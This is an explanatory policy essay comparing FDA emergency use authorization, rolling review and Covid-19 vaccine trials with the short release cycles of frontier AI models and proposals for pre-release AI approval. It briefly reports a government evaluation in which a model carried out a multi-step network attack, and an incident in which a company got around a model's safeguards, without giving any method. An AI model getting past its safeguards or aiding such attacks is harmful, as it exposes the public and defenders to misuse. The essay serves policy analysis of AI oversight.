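# Emergency Use Authorization and Rolling Review as Precedents for Fast AI Release Cycles

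## Why compare AI releases with emergency drug approval?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Testing and review usually take years, but regulators have quicker procedures for urgent cases. An emergency use authorization (EUA) permits the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, with less evidence than full approval requires. In a rolling review, a regulator assesses data in batches as they arrive, before the application is complete. Both helped bring the first Covid-19 vaccines into use in under a year.

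Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release products on a much shorter schedule. Google launched its Gemini 3 Pro model on 18 November 2025. If the model had been a new drug and Google had sent the FDA a complete application that day, the standard review would have ended on 18 November 2026. By that date Google had released at least eight later general-purpose models, and it no longer offers Gemini 3 Pro.

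AI models do not need approval from a US regulator before release. Since 2023, some scientists, companies and officials have proposed requiring it, often using the FDA as an example. The obvious objection is that approval would delay releases. Drug regulators have already had to find ways to decide quickly without giving up on testing, so their emergency procedures are worth studying, whether or not they suit AI.

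### How the FDA approves a drug

*How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018), written for the US Congress, describes how American drug law grew stricter in steps. A 1906 act banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require companies to show that their products were safe or effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a tranquilizer sold in Europe, had caused deaths and birth defects.

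The FDA sets out the current steps in a teaching case about a fictional company with a new diabetes drug. Before testing the drug in people, the company must file an investigational new drug application containing its animal study results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. An institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists, separately checks the plan and the consent forms. The FDA has 30 days to object, and it can impose a "clinical hold" and tell the company what to fix. If it raises no objection, the trial may start.

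Trials then run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of volunteers to work out the dose, how the body processes it and what immediate side effects it has. In phases 2 and 3, they enrol larger groups of people with the disease to test whether the drug works, and they keep watching for harm. Throughout, the company must tell the FDA within seven days about any suspected reaction that kills a participant or threatens a life, and within 15 days about other serious unexpected reactions. The company and the FDA usually meet at the end of phase 2 to discuss the design of phase 3, including the main outcome it will measure. According to the FDA, only 9 percent of drugs reach phase 3.

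For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful phase 3 trials, because one good result can be a fluke. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that the default would be one trial plus supporting evidence, which the law had allowed since 1997. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, thought the FDA might go back to two trials, since both officials who announced the change had left. But on 24 June the agency issued draft guidance that widens the use of single trials, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, so one trial remains the default for now.

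After phase 3, the company submits a new drug application, which contains everything from the animal studies to the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A standard review of a new type of drug then takes ten months, or twelve from submission. Priority review, for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious condition, takes eight months from submission. For some other applications, standard review takes ten months in total and priority review takes six. Reviewers assess whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently. After approval, the FDA can still order further studies, change the label or restrict distribution.

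In June 2025, the FDA began a pilot programme that offers even faster reviews, of one to two months, to selected drugs that fit national health priorities. A year later, Turow counted 22 vouchers for these reviews and seven approvals. The programme's future is uncertain because the commissioner who championed it, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026.

Review is the shortest part of drug development. According to the FDA's teaching case, discovery and laboratory work take three to six years, clinical trials take six to seven years, and review takes six to twelve months. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured development times for 340 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022, starting from the application to begin human testing. For medicines in no expedited programme, the median time was 7.2 years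 to the application for approval and 8.3 years to approval itself. For those in at least one programme, the medians were 6.0 and 7.0 years. The programmes may not account for the whole difference, because companies can qualify for some of them by showing promising early results, and promising drugs may move faster anyway. Even if the FDA could review an application in a day, a typical drug would still need six or seven years of trials.

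### How often new models come out

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that they usually cost more to develop than other AI systems, have abilities that people could misuse, and create risks for society at large. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are three of the main developers. The table lists their main releases since late 2025, including some smaller or cheaper versions, and the number of days since the same company's previous entry.

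| Developer | Model | Release | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | at most 125 |
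| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected companies only) | 7 April 2026 | at most 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | at most 51 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | by 12 June 2026 | at most 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | at most 161 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 29 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 64 |
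| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 41 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 28 |

The OpenAI rows stop at April 2026, though the company later released GPT-5.6. The Anthropic rows omit some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, so the gaps shown for Anthropic are upper limits. OpenAI's average gap over the period was about 40 days and Google's about 45. Google also released two adaptations of Gemini 4 Carbon, called Hydrogen and Neon, within eight days of Carbon. By early December it had discontinued Gemini 4 Argon, less than eight weeks after general release, and the FDA may take longer than that to decide whether an application is complete.

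These gaps show the mismatch at its worst, because most of the entries are updates. In Google's list, only Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon were new models rather than developments of earlier ones. A regulator that examined only new models would have had 329 days between those two, while one that examined every entry would have had eight more models to review in a year. Skipping updates would be risky, though, because an update can add a dangerous ability.

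It is also not always clear what the regulator would be examining. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with a set of safeguards, and gave a restricted group Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Two examiners could reach different verdicts on the model if one tested it without safeguards and the other tested the public version.

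### How long testers get

Before release, developers and outside groups run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes one such test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people 20 hours.

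Time for such tests has been short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Its report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Testers previously had months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). They had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week by 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

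That report concerns one company, and a short test can still be good if software runs most of it. But efficiency alone seems unlikely to explain a cut from six months to under a week, especially since the testers complained about it.

By 2026 the leading American developers were also voluntarily giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department. In May, Ball and Frazier suggested that this testing take place two or three weeks before general release, a period they thought companies might accept to avoid blame for a later cyberattack. They were worried that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare.

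Some developers now limit access to a model for a period before releasing it to the public. Google gave participants in its Fairwind Program access to Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, each 13 days before everyone else. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months after it gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. These intervals do not measure the time spent on formal safety tests, which may have begun much earlier.

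A three-week test would take up about half of OpenAI's average gap between releases. That is a real burden for a company racing its competitors, but it is far shorter than drug trials, and some of the testing could overlap with development. Funding may be as much of a constraint as time. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessment. In 2022 the FDA charged $3.1 million, more than a fifth of that budget, for a single drug application with clinical data, to help pay for timely reviews.

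### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

People who call for an FDA for AI usually have in mind what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to permit or refuse its release. Without required tests, the regulator would have little to base its decision on. The power to refuse matters too, because a rule that only makes companies report their test results, as a 2023 order by President Biden did for some AI models, does not let the government block a release. A company that needs the regulator's consent has a reason to run the tests the regulator wants, and to run them properly. It also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since it will need consent again for its next product.

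The proposal had reached the US Congress by 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a Senate hearing that he favoured "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licensing the same year. Microsoft, the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, were among those who suggested some form of licence, but they differed over whether it should cover developing a model, deploying it or running a large data centre. A federal advisory committee drew on a different part of the FDA's approach, its system for collecting reports of harm after a product is on sale.

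Libertarian writers quickly opposed licensing, arguing that self-regulation and legal liability could deal with the harms. Carpenter and Ezell took no side on whether approval regulation is worth its costs in medicine. They complained that much of the debate relied on "vague metaphors", and doubted that the drug regime would suit frontier AI without major changes.

The idea reached the White House in spring 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on new models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) both reported the remark. Hassett said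 that models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released to the public once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

Comparing AI releases with drug approval makes the FDA's standard seem stricter than it is. The agency judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, rather than proving the drug safe, and it can later change its decision. AI developers would face a harder standard than drug companies do if they had to prove a general-purpose model safe for everything people might do with it.

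Ball and Frazier, writing the day before Hassett spoke, thought it unlikely that existing law let the president compel developers to submit models. Industry and other parts of the White House also pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, left out mandatory approval. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, concluded that the order had ruled out an FDA for AI while building a government benchmark that a mandatory regime would need. The article's author works for Michael Posner of New York University, who had earlier made a proposal like Hassett's.

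Supporters of formal approval soon had a better argument. On 12 June the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. In an August memo, Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, argued that the government therefore already had a veto over AI releases and was using it without a consistent process. Sexton wanted mandatory vetting before release, with reversible decisions and early access for people who defend critical infrastructure, but was wary of copying the FDA because frontier models come out every few months and the agency can take years.

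### What the faster procedures change

That objection is strongest against ordinary drug approval. The faster procedures save time in different ways, and some require as much evidence as ordinary approval. Dabrowska and Thaul sort the FDA's special programmes on this basis. Priority review only shortens the FDA's review time. Fast track, for drugs that could meet an unmet need in a serious condition, offers more meetings with the FDA and the option of rolling review, but the company must supply the same kinds of evidence. Accelerated approval changes the evidence required by letting a company show an effect on a stand-in measure, such as a laboratory reading that probably predicts benefit, before anyone knows whether patients live longer or feel better.

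Wong and colleagues found that medicines with accelerated approval took a median of 4.9 years from the start of human testing to an application, compared with 7.2 years for medicines with no special programme. The median for fast track was 6.6 years, but the difference from medicines with no special programme could be due to chance. These figures exclude time saved during the review. They suggest that the large time savings in medicine come from changing the evidence a company must gather. That change also raises the risk of a wrong decision the most.

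Anyone who borrows from medicine for AI has to choose, as drug regulators do, between starting a review early and accepting less evidence. Starting early mainly takes up the regulator's staff time, some of it wasted on products that fail, while accepting less evidence exposes the public to products that a fuller test might have stopped.

| Mechanism | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization | The evidence required | During a declared emergency, the regulator permits use on less evidence than full approval needs |
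| Rolling review | The time when review happens | The regulator assesses data in batches as they arrive, before the application is complete |
| Conditional approval | The time when evidence is due | The company may sell the product on incomplete evidence, but must supply the rest by set dates |
| Adaptive trial | The design of the test | Researchers may change the trial as results come in, under rules they fixed in advance |

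## How were Covid-19 vaccines tested in under a year?

Developing a new vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a summary by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. According to BioCentury, when the US government promised a Covid-19 vaccine within months, sceptics replied that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. The American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech won US authorization for their vaccine, though not full approval, 336 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

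Covid-19 vaccines were tested quickly partly because the review was quick and partly because of the pandemic. A vaccine's main trial could end only when enough participants had fallen ill, which happened sooner because the virus was widespread.

### From the virus sequence to the first injections

The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention released the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and Pfizer and BioNTech date the start of their project to the same day. Their vaccine uses tiny particles of fat to carry messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells follow the instructions and make the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The immune system learns to recognize the protein and can then attack the virus.

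The companies began testing in people in April. In the American part of phase 1, they compared two candidate vaccines at increasing doses in groups of 15 people, 12 of whom received a vaccine and three a placebo. They chose one candidate, given as two 30-microgram doses 21 days apart. The large trial started on 27 July and had enough cases for its final analysis by 14 November. Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November.

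Britain cleared the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, before the United States did, according to Fortune's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is first to win U.S. approval* (2020). On 10 December the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the application, according to Mezher's *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (2020). Americans received their first doses outside the trials on 14 December.

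Moderna, an American company that also used mRNA, kept a similar pace. It finalized its vaccine's sequence in mid-January (*Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*) and started phase 1 on 16 March, phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July (*Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*). The Moderna case counts in the table come from *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
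|---|---|---|
| Work on the vaccine begins | 10 January 2020 | Mid-January 2020 |
| First volunteers | April | 16 March |
| Phase 2 | Part of the large trial | Separate trial, from May |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | July |
| People in the large trial | About 43,500 | About 30,400 |
| Cases, vaccine against placebo | 8 against 162 | 11 against 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0 percent | 94.1 percent |
| US authorization | 11 December | Later in December |

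### What the Pfizer trial measured

Researchers randomly assigned about 43,500 people aged 16 or over, at 152 sites in six countries, to receive two injections of either the vaccine or salt water. Neither the participants nor the staff who checked them for side effects knew who had received the vaccine. Anyone who developed symptoms of a respiratory illness had a nasal swab. A case meant at least one listed symptom, such as fever, cough or loss of smell, and a positive test. The main analysis included only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose.

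Among the roughly 36,500 people in that analysis with no sign of earlier infection, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill. The groups were almost equal in size, and researchers had followed them for almost the same time, so the vaccine reduced cases by about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, relative to the placebo group's rate. The margin of error on this efficacy estimate ran from about 90 to 98 percent. Both the estimate and its lower limit were far above the FDA's requirements of at least 50 percent and more than 30 percent, respectively.

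Moderna's separate trial of a different vaccine produced almost the same result, which makes a fluke even less likely. There was less evidence on severe illness. The Pfizer trial had only ten severe cases after the first dose, nine of them in the placebo group. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) reported signs of a benefit but called the data too limited for firm conclusions.

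### Why the trial ended when enough people fell ill

The main result of a trial with 43,500 participants came from the 170 who caught Covid-19. Researchers estimate efficacy from how those cases divide between the vaccine and placebo groups. They learn little from participants who never catch the virus, since most of them would have stayed well on the placebo too.

If a vaccine does nothing and the groups are equal, each new case has an even chance of falling in either group. With four cases, all four would fall in the placebo group by luck in one trial out of 16. The chance of a split as lopsided as 8 to 162 among 170 cases is negligible.

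By the same reasoning, if a vaccine has efficacy *e*, the share of all cases that should occur in the vaccine group is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*). That share is 50 percent for a useless vaccine, 41 percent if efficacy is 30 percent, and 33 percent if efficacy is 50 percent. In the Pfizer trial it was 8 out of 170, or just under 5 percent. To show that efficacy was above 30 percent, the companies needed enough cases to rule out a true share of 41 percent or more.

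The number of cases a trial needs depends on the effect the researchers hope to detect, how they divide people between the groups, and how much risk of error they accept. It does not depend on how long the trial lasts or how fast people join, as *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains for trials in a fatal nerve disease. Researchers can therefore set the number in advance and continue until they reach it, a design called an event-driven trial. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand when the trial will end.

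Pfizer set its final analysis at 164 cases, with interim analyses (planned early looks at the results) starting at 62. By 4 November, 100 days after the large trial began, there were 94 cases, and ten days later there were 170. Infections were rising rapidly that autumn, and more and more participants were at least a week past their second dose, when their illnesses began to count.

The number of cases a trial can expect is roughly the number of participants times the time each is observed times the infection rate. By 14 November, participants in Pfizer's main analysis had averaged 46 days each in the period when cases counted. If the infection rate had been a third as high, the same period would have produced about 57 cases, too few even for the first planned interim analysis. To reach the actual total of 170, the researchers would have had to observe each person for about 139 days or enrol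 about 130,000 people instead of 43,500.

With the same participants, the 170th case would have come around mid-February 2021, three months later than it did. The whole trial would have taken less than three times as long, because recruitment and the gap between doses take the same time at any infection rate. But authorization would have been delayed until 2021, even if the companies and the FDA had worked just as fast.

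*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* notes that faster transmission allows a shorter observation period for the same number of people and the same certainty. Stopping sooner without more infections would have reduced the chance of detecting a real benefit. That could still be worthwhile in a pandemic, since an earlier licence might save lives, but it would mean taking a risk on weaker evidence, which Pfizer did not have to do.

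Vaccines against rarer diseases are much harder to test. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* sets a target of 150 cases for a vaccine against Marburg, which is related to Ebola. It assumes that 1 percent of unvaccinated participants would fall ill during six months of an outbreak. At the rate in Pfizer's placebo group, about 3.6 percent would fall ill in the same time. Such a Marburg trial could last several years and span several outbreaks.

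Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, a trial was not guaranteed a quick answer. Trials of BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine, against Covid-19 often had fewer infections than researchers expected, according to *Interpreting the Results of Trials of BCG Vaccination for Protection Against COVID-19*. They recorded between 7 and 244 cases each. Pfizer had a very large trial, a highly effective vaccine and a great deal of infection around its trial sites. A company can fund a larger trial, but it can't control how well its vaccine works or how much infection there is.

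### How the companies saved time elsewhere

Some of the work was done before the pandemic. Scientists had spent years studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. They had identified the spike protein as a promising target and found two small changes that hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Pfizer and Moderna both used a spike with that shape, so the earlier work saved time without weakening the evidence for their vaccines.

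The mRNA method was less proven, since no licensed vaccine had used it before. But it let a company start from the virus's published genetic sequence, without growing the virus, and draw on its earlier work on mRNA vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company had already run more than ten animal toxicology studies with its method and considered separate ones for its Covid-19 vaccine unnecessary. At least half of the six companies in the government's vaccine programme started human trials before finishing certain animal studies.

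The evidence was weaker at the start because a related product can only suggest how a new one will behave. The risk fell more on the first volunteers than on the public, who received the vaccines after trials in tens of thousands of people. Pfizer also gave the FDA studies of its own vaccine in rats and monkeys. A rat study of fertility and development was unfinished at authorization, and the trial had excluded pregnant women, which left a gap in the evidence for people who were or might become pregnant.

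Overlapping the trial phases saved months. Companies normally study the results of one phase before paying for the next, partly to avoid spending heavily on a vaccine that will fail. One company told GAO that it might usually spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3. For Covid-19, the review took three weeks. Pfizer's protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, put all three phases into a single plan. The 360 people in phase 2 also counted towards the phase 3 results.

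All six companies still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before they moved to a large trial. Overlapping the stages mainly put money at risk, although later volunteers also joined before researchers had followed the earlier ones for long. One company chose a dose with the best chance of success instead of looking for the lowest dose that would work, knowing that people might receive more vaccine than they needed.

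The US government took on much of the financial risk through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments that it announced on 15 May 2020. The partnership aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Some of this money let companies start large-scale manufacturing during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have paid for useless doses, but starting early did not make the testing less thorough.

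Early manufacturing shortened the wait after the trials rather than the trials themselves, which is why vaccination could begin three days after authorization. Pfizer depended less on public money than Moderna did. Pfizer and BioNTech funded their own trial, and Pfizer's $1.95 billion federal deal was an order for doses, while Moderna's $2.48 billion also covered research. The totals come from ANCOR's *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022), which draws on health department figures.

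Warp Speed also backed six vaccines using three technologies, in case any failed. It picked candidates that could enter large trials between July and November 2020 and be ready for mass production. By the end of January 2021, five of the six had reached phase 3, but only Pfizer's and Moderna's had US authorization. So 336 days was how long the fastest of six well-funded projects took, and a government that backed a single vaccine could easily have waited longer.

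Some manufacturing delays persisted despite the funding. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021. Staff at one factory told GAO that they waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

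The FDA's review took 21 days, while even a priority review of a new drug normally takes eight months. It was faster partly because the agency did work in parallel. The agency had advised vaccine companies on the data it wanted, and its staff had already read Pfizer's rat toxicity studies in the paperwork for the human trials. The review team's 14 members covered statistics, toxicology, manufacturing and other subjects at the same time. Inspectors also visited six of the American trial sites.

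The FDA also had less to review. A full licence application for a vaccine typically includes at least six months of safety follow-up after the last dose, according to GAO. Pfizer's emergency application included safety data on about 38,000 people with a median follow-up of two months, the minimum the FDA had set for Covid-19 vaccines. Waiting for six months of data would have delayed the application by about four months.

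The manufacturing data were also incomplete. Pfizer had switched to larger batches, and the FDA accepted a detailed comparison of one batch from the new process with six from the old one while a fuller study continued. Of all the time-saving measures, shortening the safety follow-up lost the most evidence about the vaccine the public received. The efficacy result, however, came from a full randomized trial that had reached its planned number of cases.

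### What nobody could speed up

Slaoui compared the work to driving a racing car within its safety limits. His team had worked out which steps it could accelerate and which it should not, he explained in Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*. Some steps also have a minimum length that money cannot change. In the Pfizer trial, each person had to wait 21 days for the second dose and another seven before a Covid-19 case counted, so nobody could contribute to the main result in less than four weeks.

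However many people join a trial, researchers can't see a reaction that starts six months after vaccination until six months have passed. The FDA considered two months of follow-up a reasonable minimum because reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. It inferred this from other vaccines and acknowledged that longer follow-up might reveal further harms.

A trial can miss rare side effects if it has too few participants. With about 19,000 vaccinated people in its main safety group, the Pfizer trial had a better than 83 percent chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. The odds were poor for anything much rarer. Surveillance in the United States later found about 11 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, one would expect about half a case among everyone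 vaccinated in the trial, which had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. The trial recorded none, but two people in Britain had such reactions within days after vaccination began there.

It was also too early in December 2020 to measure how long protection would last. Later results from the same trial showed efficacy of 96 percent in the first two months after the second dose, 90 percent between two and four months, and 84 percent after that. Waiting for the last figure would have delayed authorization by months, because the participants had not yet been vaccinated for long enough.

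Authorization then made long-term measurement harder. The FDA did not consider authorization in itself a reason to end the comparison with placebo. But from December 2020, Pfizer let participants who had become eligible for vaccination learn which injection they had received, and offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that vaccinating the placebo groups made a long-term blinded study impossible. By 13 March 2021, only 8 percent of Pfizer's vaccine group and 6 percent of its placebo group had completed six months of blinded follow-up after their second dose.

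## What does an emergency use authorization demand, and how well did such decisions hold up?

US law would have let the FDA authorize Pfizer's vaccine on much less evidence than the company supplied. A product can qualify for emergency use if it "may be effective". In March 2020 the FDA authorized a malaria drug under that standard, relying on laboratory work and two small reports on patients, and it revoked the authorization 79 days later. The authorizations for Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines lasted more than four years, and the FDA ended them for reasons other than safety.

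### The legal standard

Congress created emergency use authorization in November 2003 for military emergencies. The Project BioShield Act extended it in July 2004 to attacks on civilians and to public health emergencies. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains the rules and appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*.

Before the FDA can authorize a product for emergency use, the government must formally identify a threat. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do this for an attack on the country, the Secretary of Defense for a danger to troops, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a danger to public health. The HHS Secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. In August 2025 the HHS Secretary used this wording to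 allow emergency animal drugs against New World screwworm, a parasite of livestock, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page.

For Covid-19, the HHS Secretary identified the threat on 4 February 2020 and issued a declaration for virus tests that took effect the same day. The declaration for drugs and vaccines followed on 27 March. Each product then had to meet the criteria for emergency authorization, which differ from those for full approval.

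| | Emergency use authorization | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Serious or life-threatening | Any |
| Effectiveness | It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective | Substantial evidence that the product works, normally from controlled trials |
| Benefits and risks | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Benefits outweigh risks for the use on the label |
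| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative exists | The FDA can approve a product that has rivals |
| Manufacturing | The FDA may waive or limit the usual standards | The company must meet the usual standards |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorization | No set end, though the FDA can withdraw approval |

The two standards differ most on effectiveness. For an EUA, the FDA must consider all the scientific evidence, including controlled trials "if available", so it can authorize a product without one. This makes sense for an anthrax attack, the kind of emergency Congress had in mind, because doctors could not wait for a trial and researchers could not have exposed volunteers to anthrax to run one beforehand. But in a pandemic there are plenty of patients and a trial can take just weeks, so a regulator that acts without one gives up evidence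 it could soon have.

The FDA attaches conditions to an emergency use authorization. As far as the emergency allows, it must make sure health workers and recipients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much remains unknown. It must also make sure recipients know they can refuse the product. The FDA must set rules for reporting harmful effects, and it can limit who distributes the product and who receives it.

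Use under an EUA is not legally a clinical trial, so the usual consent rules for research do not apply. Recipients get a fact sheet instead, as two senior FDA vaccine reviewers, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. There is also no comparison group, so a hospital can give an authorized drug to thousands of patients without anyone learning whether it helped them.

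The FDA can revoke an authorization if the emergency has ended, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. It must publish its reasons. Congress left these decisions to the agency's discretion, which gives courts little room to overrule them. The FDA can therefore revoke an authorization with a single letter, while a company about to lose full approval can normally ask for a hearing first.

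### The higher standard for vaccines

The FDA set out the evidence it wanted for a Covid-19 vaccine in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), nonbinding guidance published on 6 October 2020. It went well beyond "may be effective" and wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". The FDA's reason was that millions of people, including healthy ones, might receive the vaccine. Healthy people have more to lose from an uncertain drug than patients who are already dangerously ill, who may reasonably take the chance.

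The 50 percent efficacy target was the one the FDA had set in June for a full licence. An emergency application could therefore come sooner than a licence application, but the vaccine had to work just as well. The FDA also wanted:

- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose
- at least a month of safety follow-up for well over 3,000 vaccinated people
- enough severe cases in the trial, generally five or more in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse
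- detailed manufacturing information at least a month before the application
- a plan for tracking harm among people vaccinated under the authorization.

It planned to put each application before its outside advisers in public. Companies were also to work towards a full licence.

The two-month rule was partly about side effects, but Krause and Gruber also wanted to know whether protection would last. Some of the antibodies that appear soon after vaccination peak within two to four weeks, so a vaccine that relied on them might seem effective at first, but its protection could then fade. Two months was the shortest period that could give any confidence that this would not happen. It was still very short by ordinary standards. Trials of two shingles vaccines had followed participants for medians of 1.3 to 3.9 years.

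The rule became a political fight because of the presidential election on 3 November. According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), the guidance came out amid reports that the White House had blocked it. Hours earlier, the FDA had disclosed some of the same advice in briefing papers for its advisers. President Trump complained on Twitter that the rules made it harder to approve vaccines before the election and called them "just another political hit job", Roll Call reported.

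Trump was right about the timing. For Pfizer's large trial to reach a median of two months' follow-up by election day, half of its participants would have needed their second dose by 3 September and their first by 13 August, only 17 days after the trial started.

The delay to the vaccine was probably a few weeks at most. Pfizer had enough cases for a first look at the results by 4 November, and it applied for authorization just over two weeks later. Even a short delay mattered when more than a thousand Americans were dying each day. But supplies were limited at first, and a vaccine people refused to take would not have saved many lives either.

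When the FDA's advisers met on 22 October, they broadly agreed that an authorization should not rest on less than the guidance required, but some doubted that two months was enough, according to the FDA's summary (2020). RAPS reported that Sheldon Toubman, the committee's consumer representative, asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" He pointed out that the World Health Organization had recommended three.

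### Two treatments without good trials

The FDA had no such guidance for treatments in March 2020. On 28 March, the day after the declaration for drugs took effect, it authorized hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine for patients hospitalized with Covid-19 who could not join a trial. Doctors had used both drugs against malaria for decades and knew their side effects.

The evidence that the drugs worked against Covid-19 was thin, as the FDA acknowledged in a memo that June. They stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement but omitted who was in the comparison group. French researchers had found falling virus levels in 20 patients but had not assigned the treatment at random. The FDA was also concerned that supplies were running short for trials and for approved uses, which for hydroxychloroquine include lupus and arthritis,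 because so many doctors were already prescribing the drugs. The authorization let hospitals use doses from the national stockpile.

The agency revoked the authorization on 15 June. By then a randomized trial in 150 hospital patients had found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any better than standard care, and the much larger British RECOVERY trial had found no benefit to survival. Reports of serious heart problems had also continued.

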